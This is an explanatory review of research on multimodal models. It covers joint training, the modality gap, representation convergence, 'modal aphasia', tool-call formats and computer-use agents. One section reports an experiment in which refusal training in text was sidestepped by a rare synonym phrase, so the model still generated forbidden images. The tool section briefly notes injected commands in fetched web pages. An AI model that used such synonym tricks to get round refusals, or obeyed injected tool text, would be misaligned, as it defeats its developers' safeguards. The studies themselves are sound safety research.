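Training on mixed modalities seems to work better than teaching them one after another, whatever the starting point. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared joint training with teaching language, image understanding and image generation in sequence, in all six possible orders. No order matched joint training on visual tasks, even when an eighth of the data repeated earlier material to prevent forgetting.

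### Understanding and generating images

Researchers disagree about whether learning to understand images helps a joint model generate them, and whether learning to generate them helps it understand them. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that the benefit goes mostly from understanding to generation. The team held the training data for one ability at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion for another. More text improved both image understanding and generation. More image-understanding data improved generation but slightly weakened language. More image-generation data had little effect on language or image understanding.

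The models with added data also trained for longer, which could explain some of the gains. But longer training can't be enough by itself, because adding generation data also lengthened training and didn't help.

The researchers used this asymmetry to choose a training mix for their 13.5-billion-parameter model. They cut generation from 25% of the data to 5% and raised text from 50% to 70%. Accuracy on text questions rose from 52.9% to 54.3%, and on visual questions from 41.4% to 43.1%. The generated pictures followed their prompts slightly better, and their FID was almost unchanged, at 5.23 against 5.13.

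Wu and colleagues show that the two abilities can also harm each other, depending on which parameters they share. They compared models trained for one ability with models trained for both. All the models used raw image patches instead of a pretrained image encoder. Arrows in the table point from the single-purpose model to the joint one. HPSv3 estimates how much people would like a picture, and GenEval2 measures whether it contains what the prompt describes.

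| Design | Reading text in images | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens share one set of parameters | 72.0 → 72.1 | 51.2 → 51.0 | 7.05 → 5.92 |
| Separate branch for all image tokens | 66.8 → 62.1 | 57.6 → 63.5 | 7.72 → 7.97 |
| Separate branch only for images being generated | 72.1 (joint) | 64.0 (joint) | 7.90 (joint) |

When all parameters were shared, joint training slightly improved understanding but made the pictures worse. With a new branch for all image tokens, it improved the pictures but hurt understanding. Wu and colleagues suggest that one task dominates whenever both have to use the same visual parameters. In their explanation, understanding dominates in the shared model because the pretrained language parameters favour it, while generation dominates in the new branch.

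The design in the last row avoids both losses by sending clean input images through the language model and giving noisy, half-generated images their own branch. Rebuilding partly hidden images also made up 20% of this model's training mix, so the new routing may not be the only reason it avoids the losses.

With this third design, generation did help understanding when the tasks required the same knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained a model that solved geometry problems to draw and edit geometric diagrams as well, and its score on one geometry test rose from 59.9 to 65.4. When they turned the same drawing examples into written descriptions, the score rose only to 63.6, so the extra data alone did not explain the full gain. On a second geometry test, however, the descriptions helped slightly more. For tasks about three-dimensional space, training on both generation and understanding improved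 scores on eight of nine understanding tests and raised the average from 57.2 to 59.0.

These gains are consistent with the neutral result at Meta, where the generation data came from a general collection of stock photographs. Learning to draw a beach may do little to help a model read a chart, but drawing a triangle with the right angles requires some of the same knowledge as solving a problem about it.

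Other work suggests that models learn more from generation than their written answers show. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that models could express in words only part of what they had learned by generating images. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) fed features from the generation side of several models into the understanding side. This raised average scores on fine-grained visual tests by about 4 to 6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

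Wu and colleagues also compared a single model with a pipeline on image edits that require reasoning. In the pipeline, one model worked out what to change and wrote an instruction, and a second model carried it out. Both were built from the same starting model as the single system and trained on the same editing examples. The single model scored 18.9 against the pipeline's 16.7 on one test and 68.3 against 66.5 on another, although the pipeline did better on the logic puzzles in the first test. Using the same starting model makes this a fair test of joining the two steps, but it removes a pipeline's main practical advantage, which is that a developer can choose a much stronger model to plan the edit. A stronger planner might easily make up a difference of two points.

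## Do the modalities share one representation, and does knowledge cross between them?

A model can have one representation for text and images in three senses. The modalities may share weights, so that the same parameters process both. They may have similar internal vectors for related content, such as a photo of a dog and the sentence "a dog on a beach". They may also share knowledge, so that the model can use a fact it learned from pictures when it answers in words.

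A model's design shows whether its modalities share weights. Transfusion uses one set of weights for everything, while BAGEL has two towers that interact only through attention. Whether the modalities have similar vectors or share knowledge has to be measured, and shared weights guarantee neither. For example, one network can keep photos and sentences in separate regions of its vector space. Similar arrangements of the same objects can also appear in two networks that have no weights in common.

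### The modality gap

The most common measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine, which CLIP's training also uses:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose a model gives a dog photo the vector (1, 0, 1) and a bus photo the vector (0, 1, 1). Their captions get (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). The cosines are:

| | Dog photo | Bus photo | Dog caption | Bus caption |
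|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bus photo | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each photo is closer to its own caption than to the other caption, so a search for the right caption would succeed. But each photo is closer to the other photo than to either caption. The first two numbers represent the content, and the third represents only whether the item is a photo or a caption.

Researchers call this separation the modality gap. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) traces the finding to Liang and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that models such as CLIP place images and text in completely separate regions. They scaled every vector to length 1 and measured the distance between the average image vector $x$ and the average text vector $y$:

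$$\text{gap} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \right\rVert$$

In the example, the gap is √2, or about 1.41, and all of it comes from the third number. Real models have hundreds of dimensions, but *Two Effects, One Trigger* found that the gap also comes from only a few of them.

CLIP's loss doesn't directly penalise a gap of this kind, because it compares a photo only with captions. The third number lowers the photo's cosine with both captions by 0.5, so the softmax and therefore the loss stay the same.

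That explains how a gap can survive training, but researchers disagree about where it comes from. Liang and colleagues proposed that the outputs of two randomly initialized encoders already occupy separate narrow cones, and that contrastive training preserves the separation. However, *Two Effects, One Trigger* reports that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, and attributes it to the imbalance of information between a detailed image and a short caption. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) still finds a gap after removing several of the suspected causes, and concludes that contrastive training itself creates the gap, whatever the data.

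Contrastive training is unlikely to be the only source of the gap between modalities. *CAFe* (2025) also found a large gap in LLaVA-OneVision, where a single network based on a language model produces the vectors for both text and images. This shows that shared weights don't close the gap by themselves. Fine-tuning with an added contrastive loss removed it.

Closing the gap isn't always useful. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes two attempts to narrow it in trained models, one by shifting all the vectors of one modality and the other by deleting the dimensions responsible. Both could make the models worse at their tasks. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's effects and remedies vary by task. In the toy example, the gap would ruin a search through a mixed collection of photos and captions, because a dog photo would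 bring up a bus photo before its own caption. It does no harm when the search covers only captions.

### Features that respond to one modality

A single cosine can't show which parts of two vectors agree. A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed picture by breaking each vector into a sum of a few learned directions:

$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a candidate "concept", such as "red" or "two women", and $z_i$ is the strength of that concept in the input. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such autoencoders on 600,000 vectors of photos and captions from each of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. They gave every concept a modality score:

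$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{average } z_i \text{ on images}}{\text{average } z_i \text{ on images} + \text{average } z_i \text{ on text}}$$

Each concept is scored from 0 (responds only to text) to 1 (responds only to images), with 0.5 meaning it responds equally to both. In all four models, most concepts scored close to 0 or 1. Weighting concepts by how much the model used them made the pattern stronger, so the separation isn't confined to rare concepts.

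The rare concepts are also unreliable. Dictionaries of 4,096 concepts trained on SigLIP 2 with five random seeds had an average similarity of only 0.16. But the 512 concepts that accounted for about 99% of the activity had a similarity of 0.92.

Although the concepts respond to different modalities, many come in matching pairs, which Papadimitriou and colleagues call bridges. Each bridge links an image concept and a text concept that point in similar directions and are both active when a photo and its caption match. For example, an image concept for surfboards links to a cluster of text concepts for related descriptions.

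Part of the separation comes from the method. Many individual concept directions did little better than chance at telling images from text, even though the same concepts were active almost exclusively for one modality. This can happen because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest concepts for each input. If "surfboard" has a strength of 0.5 for both a photo and its caption, but the caption also activates many text concepts at 0.6, the autoencoder may keep "surfboard" for the photo and drop it for the caption, although both share that direction. These four models each supplied one vector per photo or caption, so the study doesn't show how a generative backbone organises its concepts from layer to layer.

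### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The gap concerns where vectors lie. Other measures ignore location and compare which items are neighbours in each model, so they can compare an image model and a language model that have never been connected. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used such a measure to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, because the hypothesis treats images and text as shadows of the same world.

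Their measure starts from *n* photos with captions. For each pair *i*, it finds the *k* photos nearest to the photo in the image model, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$, and the *k* captions nearest to the caption in the language model, $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

If a dog photo's two nearest neighbours among the photos come from pairs 4 and 9, and its caption's two nearest among the captions come from pairs 9 and 30, the overlap is one half. Moving all the captions by the same vector wouldn't change the distances between them, so a model could have a wide modality gap and still score 1.

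Researchers compared language and image models on 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, counting how many nearest neighbours each pair had in common across the two models' representations. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with image models, and better image models shared more with language models. Among 78 image models, the most capable had the representations most similar to one another. The researchers suggest several causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

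They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Certain contrastive learners end up with vectors whose similarity reflects how often two observations occur together:

$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one phrase, two pictures occur together as often as the matching phrases do. The right-hand side is then the same for both modalities up to the constant, so a model of pictures and a model of phrases learn the same similarities. To test this on real data, the team computed which colours occur together in images and which colour words occur together in text. Both results roughly matched the layout of human colour perception.

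Real photos and captions don't correspond one to one. A caption can leave out most of a photo, and no photo fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They also note that the highest overlap between a language model and an image model was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

### What survived later tests

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. Some similarity scores rise with the length of the vectors even when the data are random. Deeper models also have an advantage because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers from the two models, and more layers give more chances of a high score by chance.

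To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photos, repeated the whole comparison many times, and set a threshold τ that chance alone seldom exceeds. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. With a standard measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to which. They present this weaker claim as a refinement of the original hypothesis and name it after Aristotle, Plato's student. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the link between performance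 and similarity holds only for the neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures that failed are global and depend on numerical values. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counts the links the two models share. This overlap also grew with model size, and it was very strongly correlated with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs.

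They then required the distances to match as well, giving each shared neighbour a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_{\text{img}} - \log d_{\text{text}}|}{\tau}\right)$$

where the two *d*s are rescaled distances and τ now sets the strictness. A 10% mismatch gets a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these settings, the local score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value. A stricter test has to lower the score, so the more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also faded. The models increasingly agree on what belongs together, but much less on how far apart things are.

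The most serious challenge is that the measured overlap depends on how many items are searched. With only 1,024 pairs, the ten nearest neighbours of a car photo may be any pictures of vehicles, because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 pairs as queries but searched much larger collections. The overlap between the neighbours found by the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with the original collection to 0.008 with 15 million pairs. In a large collection, an image model may find cars photographed from the same angle while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, and both are reasonable neighbours.

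An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But crowding alone can't explain the fall, because two image models continued to agree with each other as the collection grew. When the researchers let *k* grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap between image and text stayed stable, so the two modalities agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards more overlap levels off with recent language models, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions brought fine-grained agreement.

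They argue that the local agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is also coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. The same objection applies to the global links of You and colleagues, who used equally few pairs.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity can't determine what a representation is about, so even perfect overlap would leave that question open. If a feature responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent anything dog-shaped. Two models could share this feature, and it would be equally ambiguous in both. The paper recommends studying what models do with their representations.

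In one such test, called stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple mapping and check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tried this with networks that predict how a visual scene will change, and several stitched pairs could still plan actions successfully. LLaVA showed a similar result across modalities, where a single learned matrix was enough to make an image encoder's features useful to a language model.

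### Modal aphasia

All these comparisons concern how vectors are arranged, mostly in separate networks. To test whether knowledge crosses between modalities inside one model, researchers have to teach the model a fact in one modality, or find one it already has, and ask for it in another. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) did this with film posters, which appear often in training data but are seldom described there in detail. Aphasia is a loss of the ability to produce or understand language, and the paper uses "modal aphasia" to mean a model's failure to describe in words what it can draw accurately.

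In August 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous posters from memory and, in separate conversations without web search, to describe the same posters. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, listed requirements for each poster and graded both versions against them. The researchers checked the lists by hand. The descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the drawings about 6%.

The poster for the second Harry Potter film shows Harry with a sword. ChatGPT-5 drew it almost perfectly, but its description gave Harry a wand and wrongly added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix. Invented details like these appeared only in the descriptions.

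The grading method made the descriptions look somewhat worse. Whenever an answer contained an invented character, the team added a requirement that the character be absent, and the description containing it almost always failed that requirement. Without these added requirements, the descriptions still failed about seven times as often as the drawings in the published counts for one grading run, with 43 failures out of 122 (35%) compared with six out of 122 (5%).

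The evidence from ChatGPT-5 is also limited because OpenAI hasn't published its architecture, so the drawings may come from a separate network. Aerni and colleagues think the model uses one representation for images and text, because it can edit a picture accurately over several messages, but they acknowledge that this is speculative.

### Faces with made-up names

To remove that uncertainty, the team ran experiments on two open models, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion). They generated 600 portraits of fictional people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories, and gave each person a random name. They then trained the models to draw each person from the name alone.

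The training changed only the backbone and left the image encoders and decoders frozen, so the models stored whatever they learned about "Halsey Welson" in the same parameters that they use to write text. Both models drew the faces well, but when they were given the name and asked a multiple-choice question about a feature such as eye colour, their accuracy was about a third as high and barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

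Memorising pixels can't explain the result. In a further experiment, the team invented words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions and trained the models on 80% of the possible combinations. The models could draw the remaining combinations, so they had learned what each word meant visually. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its drawings, but did worse than chance when asked which position a word referred to.

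Aerni and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Web pages usually follow a film's title with its poster and rarely with a description of the poster, so a model gets much more practice at producing the picture from the title than at describing it. If this explanation is right, sharing parameters isn't enough for knowledge to cross between modalities, because the model must also learn in training to retrieve the stored fact from the question.

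If so, a model might do better by drawing first and then describing its drawing. When the team told ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it, the descriptions didn't improve much. But ChatGPT-5 couldn't produce an image in the middle of its reasoning, so the instruction only added words to the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on three newer models: BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and GLM-Omni, an internal model from the Chinese company Z.AI. They taught the models 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's shirt, that appeared only in training images. The models drew 31 to 61% of the facts correctly but correctly answered only 9 to 20% of written questions about them, where guessing would score 16%. SenseNova-U1 drew the right shirt number 88% of the time but never gave it in a written answer.

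For half of the invented people and objects, the researchers then added training examples in which the model draws a picture, looks at it and answers. This also helped with the other half. GLM-Omni's written answers rose from 15% to 27% correct, and to 41% when it could draw before answering. When the researchers removed the image loss from these examples, the written answers fell back to 14%. Modal aphasia therefore depends at least partly on training, but the improved model still could not state most of the facts correctly.

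None of these tests measures the largest current models. The poster result applies to one product as it was in August 2025. The team excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok 3 and 4 because they couldn't reproduce the posters, so the test can't show whether those models had the same problem in a less visible form. If a newer model described posters better, that alone wouldn't show whether it improved because it was trained on more descriptions, because it draws while it reasons, or because knowledge crosses more easily between its modalities.

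### A refusal that depended on the word

Modal aphasia could weaken safety measures that work only on text. Aerni and colleagues tested this by imagining a company that wants its model to refuse requests for pictures of feet. They first trained Janus-Pro to draw feet when a prompt contained the rare phrase "secondary balance units". Then, using only text, they trained it to refuse requests that mentioned feet, even when the word was deliberately misspelled, and to accept harmless requests.

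The finished models refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words for feet and none of the harmless requests. When the prompt said "secondary balance units", they refused only 24%, although the figure varied a lot between training runs. The models could also still draw feet, and produced recognisable ones when the researchers skipped the written reply and made them start directly on an image.

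The experiment shows that refusal training can leave the forbidden ability in place, but it is less certain that modal aphasia explains the failure to refuse. The refusal examples didn't include the rare phrase, and a text-only model might also fail to refuse a request that used a synonym missing from its safety training. A clearer test would compare this model with one that can explain in words what "secondary balance units" means. If the second model refused much more often, modal aphasia would be the likely cause.

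### The same answer in text and in an image

Knowledge can also fail to cross in the other direction, from text to images. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, collected 2,164 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A model answers each question first in text, then with an image that contains the written answer. In a control task, it receives the correct answer and only has to write it in an image. Another model grades all three responses on whether the answer is legible, complete and correct.

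The models did well at answering in text and at copying a given answer into an image, but they did far worse when they had to work out the answer and write it in the image. How well a model copied text had almost no correlation with how well it answered in images, so poor lettering doesn't seem to be the main cause.

One possible reason is that image-generation training mostly pairs pictures with descriptions, so a model may treat a question as a scene to illustrate. Not all image generators have this limit, though, because the researchers found that LongCat, a specialised image model, could answer some questions legibly in a picture.

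### Facts edited in text

Knowledge editing gives more control because researchers change one fact and observe what else changes. An editing method finds the feed-forward layers that help a language model recall a fact and adjusts their parameters without retraining the model. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three such methods to edit 2,971 facts, for example changing the colour of apples to blue. They then asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning its colour.

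The method called PMET gave these results, in per cent:

| Model | New fact in text completion | New fact in image | New fact in written reasoning | New fact in image after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

BLIP3o-4B's 18.5% was the highest overall image score for any model and method without reasoning. In text, success reached about 92% for some kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or location.

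Some of this gap arises because the edit often failed to spread even within text. The text score checks only whether the first token of the completion is right, and only for the exact sentence used in the edit. When asked to write down what it knew about the subject, the model included the new fact only about half the time.

The rest of the loss occurs between the words and the picture. Gao and colleagues point out that a slight shift in the language model's vectors is enough to change the next word, but the picture changes only if the shift also reaches the vectors that guide the image generator. Ovis-U1 compresses its language vectors before they reach the generator, which can filter out small shifts. After Ovis-U1 wrote out the new fact, the vectors guiding the generator moved more than eight times as far, and the model's image score nearly tripled. In BLIP3o-4B, the edit itself caused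 a much larger shift, yet most pictures still showed the old fact, so the direction of the shift matters as well as its size.

In all three models, the language model passes vectors to a separate transformer that generates the image. The results therefore can't show how an edit would spread in a design like Transfusion, where the same parameters predict words and remove noise from images. A developer who corrects a fact in one of these three models has to check separately whether its images reflect the correction.

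## How are tool calls and computer actions represented?

A person usually decides what to do with a model's written answer or picture, but a program acts on a tool call directly. As in the calendar example, the model only writes the call as text, and the program runs outside the network. A model that operates a computer works the same way, except that its text contains screen positions and keystrokes.

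### One tool call, token by token

OpenAI (2025) published a full description of harmony, the format that its downloadable gpt-oss models use for conversations and tool calls. In one example, a user asks about the weather in "SF".

The app's developer first describes the available tools in the prompt. Each description gives the tool's name, a comment on its purpose, and the name and type of each argument. The weather tool, get_current_weather, takes a location, which can be any text, and an optional unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Because these descriptions are ordinary text tokens, a model can call a tool that didn't exist when it was trained.

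After the user's question, the model writes a line of reasoning, which notes that it needs the weather function. It then produces the call:

| Marker | Number in the token list | Text after the marker |
|---|---|---|
| start of a message | 200,006 | assistant |
| channel, which separates reasoning, tool calls and answers | 200,005 | commentary to=functions.get_current_weather |
| data type | 200,003 | json |
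| start of the content | 200,008 | {"location":"San Francisco"} |
| end of a call | 200,012 | none |

JSON is a common text format for names and values. The markers are in the same list as words and digits, and the model predicts them the same way. In one of the guide's samples, the digit 2 is number 17 in that list.

When the end-of-call marker appears, the software stops generating. It reads the name and the arguments, runs the function and adds the result, {"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}, to the sequence as a new message labelled with the function's name. Then it opens another message for the model, which can answer the user or make a further call. If the software didn't stop at the marker, the model would keep predicting likely tokens and might generate a false weather report.

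The result has no unit, so the model has to infer that 20 means 20 °C from the tool's description, which gives Celsius as the default. Tool results also appear in the same sequence as instructions, which matters because a fetched web page may contain text that reads like a command. Harmony ranks tool results below every other kind of message when instructions conflict, but the model has to learn to follow that ranking.

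The *harmony tool parser* in vllm-mlx, a program for running models, finds calls in a model's output by searching for text patterns built from the markers. Such software can miss a call. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer's post on the forum of the software framework LangChain, describes an agent that handled questions well when they needed only a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed about five or more, the software sometimes treated the raw text of a call as the final answer and ended the run without executing the call.

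The software can also cause errors when it formats the model's input. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that prompts in the wrong format at least make the models worse at calling functions.

### How models learn to call tools

Ordinary web text contains almost no tool calls, so a model has few examples to learn from. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write its own. They gave GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a few demonstrations for each of five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into a large collection of web text. Software ran every call and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict.

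One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." A calculator call before "29%" returns 0.29. For a call at position *i*, the filter uses a weighted version of the next-token loss, where *z* is any extra text placed in front:

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})$$

It keeps the call if

$$\min\big(L_i(\text{nothing}),\ L_i(\text{call without result})\big) - L_i(\text{call with result}) \ge \tau$$

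The weights start at one third for the first token and reach zero after five tokens, so the filter keeps a call only if it helps predict the tokens right after it. Suppose the first token is "29", and GPT-J gives it a probability of 2% without the result and 90% with it. The loss on that token falls from 3.91 to 0.11, and a third of the difference is 1.27. If the other tokens don't change, the call passes a threshold of 1 but not 2. The filter includes a comparison with a call that has no result because the wording of a question can itself give a hint. At a threshold of 1, the filter left 18,526 examples for question answering but only 994 for the calculator.

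Schick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls. On three tests of completing factual statements, the finished model scored 5.2 to 18.6 points higher than the best version of GPT-J without tools, and it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. It sent 98.1% of these questions to the question-answering tool, which was another language model with access to a collection of documents, so the scores partly reflect how good that tool was. To prevent endless loops, the researchers allowed at most one call per input, so the model couldn't use one result to decide on the next call.

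Toolformer's training penalised the model for failing to predict the results as well as its own words. Developers now usually fine-tune on complete conversations that include tool calls and leave the result tokens out of the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model should write token } i \\ 0 & \text{if it comes from a tool or a user} \end{cases}$$

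In the weather example, the loss covers the reasoning, the call and the final answer, but not the temperature the tool returns. The model still attends to the temperature when it predicts the answer. Without this mask, training would reward the model for guessing the weather, which the tool is meant to make unnecessary.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the calls in its examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own calls, software runs them, and a checker scores the outcome, for instance by testing whether a program works. With *R* as the score of an attempt and *b* as the average score, a simple version adjusts the parameters θ in the direction

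$$(R - b) \sum_i m_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

This makes the model's tokens more likely after a good attempt and less likely after a bad one. The mask still applies to the result tokens, because the model didn't generate them. A model can learn when to search again after a poor result, even if no example shows it. But the score covers only what the checker measures, so a call with a harmful side effect can still get the maximum score.

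### Forcing valid syntax

A missing bracket can make a call unreadable. OpenAI notes that describing the required format in the prompt influences the output but doesn't guarantee it. For a guarantee, the developer has to enforce a grammar during generation, a method called constrained decoding. At each step, the software works out the set *A* of tokens that could continue a valid call. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

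$$p'(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} p(y)} & \text{if } x \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in kelvin, and the model is about to write the unit in its call to a weather tool. It gives "kelvin" a probability of 60%, "celsius" 30% and "fahrenheit" 10%, where each word is one token. The tool accepts only "celsius" and "fahrenheit", so the software removes "kelvin" and raises the others to 75% and 25%. The call then succeeds in a unit the user didn't ask for, and the answer is right only if the model notices and converts the number. Without this constraint, the call would probably have failed, and the model would have learned about the problem from the error message.

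A grammar can check the form of an argument but not whether it is true. For the misread concert poster, the correct "18:00" and the wrong "20:00" are both valid times. Similarly, the weather tool's description asks for a city and a state, but a call with only "San Francisco" passes because any text is a valid location. The missing state does no harm here, but with "Springfield" the tool might return the weather for the wrong town. Developers can add checks on content, such as rejecting a calendar entry in the past, but only for mistakes they anticipate.

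### From a screenshot to a click

Many programs offer no tool for a model to call, but a model can still operate them through the screen, as a person does. The software sends a screenshot, the model replies with a click or keystrokes, and the software carries out the action and sends the next screenshot. An and colleagues list several datasets for training this skill. The datasets pair screenshots or structured descriptions of an interface with actions on websites, phones and desktop computers.

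Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) illustrates tool calls with a spreadsheet that is missing the total for June. The June column contains 130, 52 and 18. The model calls a click tool with the position (210, 237) to select the empty cell, then calls a keyboard tool with "200" and the Enter key. A grading program opens the saved file and checks that the cell shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. If the model had misread 52 as 62, it would have typed 210 into the correct cell, and the tool call would still have been syntactically valid.

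Some models give positions in pixels, and others use a grid from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. For a grid position (*X*, *Y*) on a screen *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, the software computes

$$x = \frac{X}{1000}\,W, \qquad y = \frac{Y}{1000}\,H$$

On a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 on each axis, the position (500, 250) is halfway across the screen and a quarter of the way down. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is pixel (960, 270). The software must use the conversion that matches the model's output. If a model outputs the pixel position (960, 270) and the software treats it as a grid position, the click lands at about pixel (1843, 292), near the right edge.

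One step on this grid is almost two pixels wide, which is precise enough for nearly any button. Finding the right numbers is harder. If the model divides the screen into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, as Gemma 4 12B does with images, a button of 24 by 24 pixels fills at most a quarter of one patch, so the model has to locate it within a single token. Also, if each number is one token and the correct number is 500, next-token training penalizes probability placed on 499 as much as probability placed on 900. Reinforcement learning can instead reward every click that lands inside the button.

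A click is a single discrete action, and the model can wait for a new screenshot before the next click. A robot arm needs a continuous stream of commands, so its actions need other representations.

### Clicks, labels and code

Software can also number each button and text field, so that the model replies with a number instead of a position. The model then doesn't have to aim, but it can choose only from the elements the software has found. Web pages usually list their buttons in the page source. But Office for the web draws much of its interface as a picture, and Artificial Analysis notes that a program therefore can't read the spreadsheet grid from the source. Numbering based on the source would leave out the cells.

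Models have also become much better at locating what to click. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can point to a described element in a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. If every click in a task were as hard as those in the test and no miss could be corrected, a model with 92.7% accuracy would get through 20 clicks without an error 22% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model with 76.9% accuracy. Real tasks are easier because most targets are larger and the next screenshot shows whether a click worked.

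Artificial Analysis built 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web that models had to complete from screenshots alone. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Terra, Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen was the larger problem, causing 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models the firm examined closely. Most of the points the top models lost came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line.

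The firm then gave the models the same files without a browser. The models could run code, view images and declare the task finished. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, and the cost of an attempt fell from $0.17 to about $0.09 for Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus 5.5. Code can read the exact number in a cell, so the model doesn't have to recognise digits in a picture. Code can also change a thousand cells in one step. On a set of longer banking tasks, Terra cost about 80% less with code than with the browser.

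When a model can use a program through code or a well-defined tool, clicking adds unnecessary steps. Office tasks suit code because programs can read and edit office files directly. But a booking website or an old company database may be usable only through its screen.

### Results on longer tasks

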